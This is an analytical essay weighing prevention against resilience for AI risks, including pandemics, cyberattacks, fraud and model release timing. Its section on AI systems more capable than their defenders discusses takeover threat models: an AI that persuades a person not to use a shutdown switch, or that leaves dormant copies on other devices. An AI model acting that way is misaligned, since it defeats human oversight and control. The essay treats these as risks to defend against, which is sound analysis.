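Biology may favour the attacker more than software does. Once someone has written a software patch, copying it costs almost nothing. A contagious virus copies itself, but people have to make every mask and every dose of vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, besides information, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them, and that society can make each of these harder to acquire.

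Suppose an attack has five steps, and a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to 17%. If controls on materials then cut the chance at one step to 10%, the overall chance falls to 2.4%, which is lower than before AI helped. A strong barrier at one step can therefore cancel AI's help with all five, as long as the attacker can't find a way round it.

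This is a good argument, but it mainly supports prevention, because screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials prevent misuse by controlling materials instead of models. After a pathogen was released, society would have to rely on slower measures. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, for example, no regulator had authorised a vaccine against the virus by day 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that defences against ordinary bioterrorism will work against the AI-assisted kind. The same types of defence should work, but they may have to be much better if AI increases the number of attackers. If controls miss one attacker in 100, they would probably stop all of a group of five, but 500 attackers would produce about five successful attacks.

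### Harm that can't be undone

Resilience may come too late for some harms, which strengthens the case for preventing them. A vaccine can't help people who died before it was ready. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage becomes permanent unless someone interrupts it early. They give the example of sudden mass job losses, which could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

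Releasing a model can be irreversible too. A company that withholds a model's weights this year can release them next year, but it can't take back weights it has already released. Suppose an open release would bring £10 billion of benefits, a year's delay would cost £1 billion of that, and the model would have a 5% chance of doing £100 billion of harm.

- Releasing it now is worth £5 billion on average.
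- If a year of testing would show whether the harm is real, waiting is worth £8.55 billion, because the company would release the model only in the 95% of cases where it is safe.
- If the year would teach nobody anything and defences stayed the same, waiting is worth £4 billion.

A delay therefore has to produce either information or better defences. Relatedly, *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments keep their options open by building the institutions to govern very powerful AI in advance, because nobody knows what such AI will be able to do.

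Prevention can also be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on AI would permanently expand the state's power over what people may build and publish. But in the history of encryption they recount, the US government eventually lifted its restrictions after court rulings and a change of policy. Legislators can repeal a bad law, though it may take years, so the risk of lasting harm is a stronger argument against releasing a dangerous model than against a temporary restriction.

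### How slower release helps defenders

Defenders may have to prepare for one new capability after another. If each needs its own defence, then on average

*undefended capabilities = (time to build a defence − adaptation window) / time between new capabilities*

as long as building a defence takes longer than the window. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears in a leading model every six months, becomes widely available six months later, and takes 18 months to defend against. At any time, attackers can then use about two capabilities for which no defence is ready. If developers delay wide release by another six months, that falls to one. Slowing development so that a new capability appears only once a year has the same effect.

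Masks, clean air and offline backups protect people from many threats at once, including some that nobody has foreseen, while preventive measures often have to be rebuilt for each new threat. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the rules on nuclear weapons have lasted for decades, but controls on AI would have to be extended to each new generation of models and then to whatever dangerous digital technology comes next.

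A company acting alone can delay wide availability only until a competitor catches up. If a rival is four months behind and releases its model immediately, a six-month delay gains only four months. This is why the petition's signatories want an international framework. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objects that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His objection is stronger against halting development than against delaying release, because a company that keeps a finished model private for a few months can still work on the next one.

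The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection. It accepts that AI is unusually dangerous, but concludes that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries improve their ability to attack. Staged release largely answers this objection, because vetted defenders can use the model before attackers can. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. A halt in development would keep the next model from defenders as well as attackers. But open-source maintainers already had more reports of flaws than they could handle in 2026, so extra time might help them more than a model that finds even more flaws.

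A longer delay from prevention matters less if nobody uses the time to prepare. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only months, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that investing in resilience is the urgent priority. Toner likewise values delay mainly because it gives people time to prepare.

### Who bears the cost

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience, unlike limits on what companies may release, imposes no costs on AI developers. Taxpayers may object, however, if they have to pay for the defences that make a risky model tolerable while its developer keeps the profit from releasing it.

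This also creates a moral hazard, where people take more risks because others bear the consequences. Suppose the £200 million programme from the first example halves the damage from an attack. If a developer responds by relaxing its safeguards until the capability is twice as likely to reach an attacker, expected harm returns to its original level and the public has lost £200 million. Developers may not react this strongly, but they have a commercial reason to favour resilience. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls a "resilience ecosystem" essential whether or not society can adapt to AI in the normal way. That may well be right, but OpenAI also benefits from this view because it would otherwise face tighter restrictions.

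Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions put the burden on companies that make useful tools instead of the criminals who misuse them. They also support requirements for transparency and audits. But a developer decides how freely to release its model, so it is reasonable to make it pay for some of the resulting harm. Governments could do this through liability or a levy. They could also allow the release of the most dangerous capabilities only once specified defences are in place.

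Prevention creates a moral hazard of its own. A government that believes safeguards and restricted release will prevent misuse may see little reason to buy masks or help hospitals back up their records. If someone then steals a model's weights, or finds a much cheaper way to train an equally capable model, the damage will be greater because the government did not prepare.

Jackson notes that among organisations that use AI, one careless company can also expose everyone connected to it. Careful companies may then spend less on their own protection, because it does little good if harm can reach them through a less careful partner. He thinks companies need to cooperate, perhaps led by government.

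### What prevention costs

Prevention can block useful work as well as harm. It also gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a restriction needs stronger justification if it addresses harm that hasn't happened yet, if it limits people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal democratic procedures. A presidential order banning the release of open-weight models would meet all three conditions, while a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would meet at most two.

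They cite earlier cases in which American politicians overreached. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, covering people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping, so a successful ban would have made many people less safe.

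Concentrating AI in a few companies also has technical risks. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single weakness can affect all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only the developers' own staff would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

These drawbacks depend on the kind of prevention. Testing a model before release takes little power away from anyone. Banning open weights would take away a lot, and the ban would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and supporters of open release should also have to say what evidence would change their minds.

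### AI systems more capable than their defenders

Most resilience measures rely on adversaries having limited time and skill. A criminal may try one route into a hospital's network and give up when it fails. Suppose there are ten routes, and the hospital has a 90% chance of blocking each. A criminal who tries one gets in 10% of the time. If the chances are independent, an AI system that tries all ten gets in 65% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, the hospital would have to block each route about 99% of the time.

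The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring AI systems and defending their likely targets are useful while AI is close to human ability, since they buy time to find better solutions. Against a much more capable AI, it thinks people would need to ensure that the system didn't want to harm them in the first place. It illustrates the difference with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but nothing protects you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*, a January 2026 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, argues that survival probably depends on countries agreeing to limit AI that can outthink people until alignment catches up.

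Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about resilience. He separates cases in which people could regain control only with extreme losses from cases in which they couldn't regain it at all, and he thinks good preparation could move some cases from the second group to the first. Defences that relied on physical and mathematical limits wouldn't require people to outsmart the AI. For example, engineers could build autonomous machines whose hardware won't operate without a cryptographic key, and power plants could have shutdown switches that only a person can operate. He also suggests that such defences might deter an AI by making it less sure that a takeover would work.

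He considers this politically easier than pausing AI development, which is probably true. But a switch that only a person can operate doesn't help if the AI persuades that person not to use it. He also warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices. His proposals are worthwhile because they would make a takeover harder, but they don't justify building a system that nobody knows how to align.

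The expected-harm model must also change for this risk, because no human attacker is involved. Its first two factors become the chance that someone builds such a system and the chance that it turns against people. Alignment and slower development aim to reduce those. Resilience still aims to reduce the last two factors, but it might have very little effect against a sufficiently capable AI.

### Comparing the two by type of risk

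The best balance between prevention and resilience depends on the risk. The table's entries are rough judgements based on the evidence about each risk.

| Risk | Speed of harm | Can people undo it? | Possible attackers | Benefit of resilience if no AI attack comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Weeks to months, with cases doubling every few days at first | They can stop the spread but not reverse the deaths | Few now, but more if AI replaces scarce skills | High: fewer ordinary infections and better protection from natural pandemics |
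| Cyberattack on essential services | Minutes to days | Mostly, with clean backups, though not deaths or stolen data | Many, from lone criminals to states | High: protection from ordinary hacking, faulty updates and power cuts |
| Fraud and deception | Minutes to weeks | Partly: banks can repay money, but damaged trust may last | Very many | High: less ordinary fraud |
| Accidents with AI agents | Seconds to days | Usually | None needed | Moderate: faster recovery from other computer failures |
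| Highly capable AI that resists control | Unknown, possibly too fast for people to respond | Perhaps not | None needed | Moderate: essential services that can run without networks |

Fraud is the clearest case for resilience. So many people can already use AI to deceive others that restricting one more model would achieve little. Each case also does limited damage, and banks can often compensate the victims. For cyberattacks, a short period of restricted access is worthwhile if defenders use it, but most of the lasting benefit comes from repairs and backups.

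The risk of an engineered pandemic justifies more prevention, particularly controls on materials, because few attackers are capable of causing one so far and a single success could kill millions. It also justifies extensive work on resilience, since any of those controls may fail. Prevention matters most for highly capable AI that resists control, because society might not get a chance to recover.

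The last column can settle decisions that the expected-harm model leaves open. With prevention in place, the £200 million resilience programme prevented only £50 million of expected harm from AI. If it consisted of better ventilation that also prevented £170 million of harm from ordinary illness, its total benefit would exceed its cost. Jackson makes the same point about biosecurity, which helps against natural disease whether or not AI-assisted attacks happen. He adds that most resilience measures work without anyone establishing who or what caused an incident. The case for a programme useful only against AI attacks depends much more on how likely those attacks are and how well prevention works.
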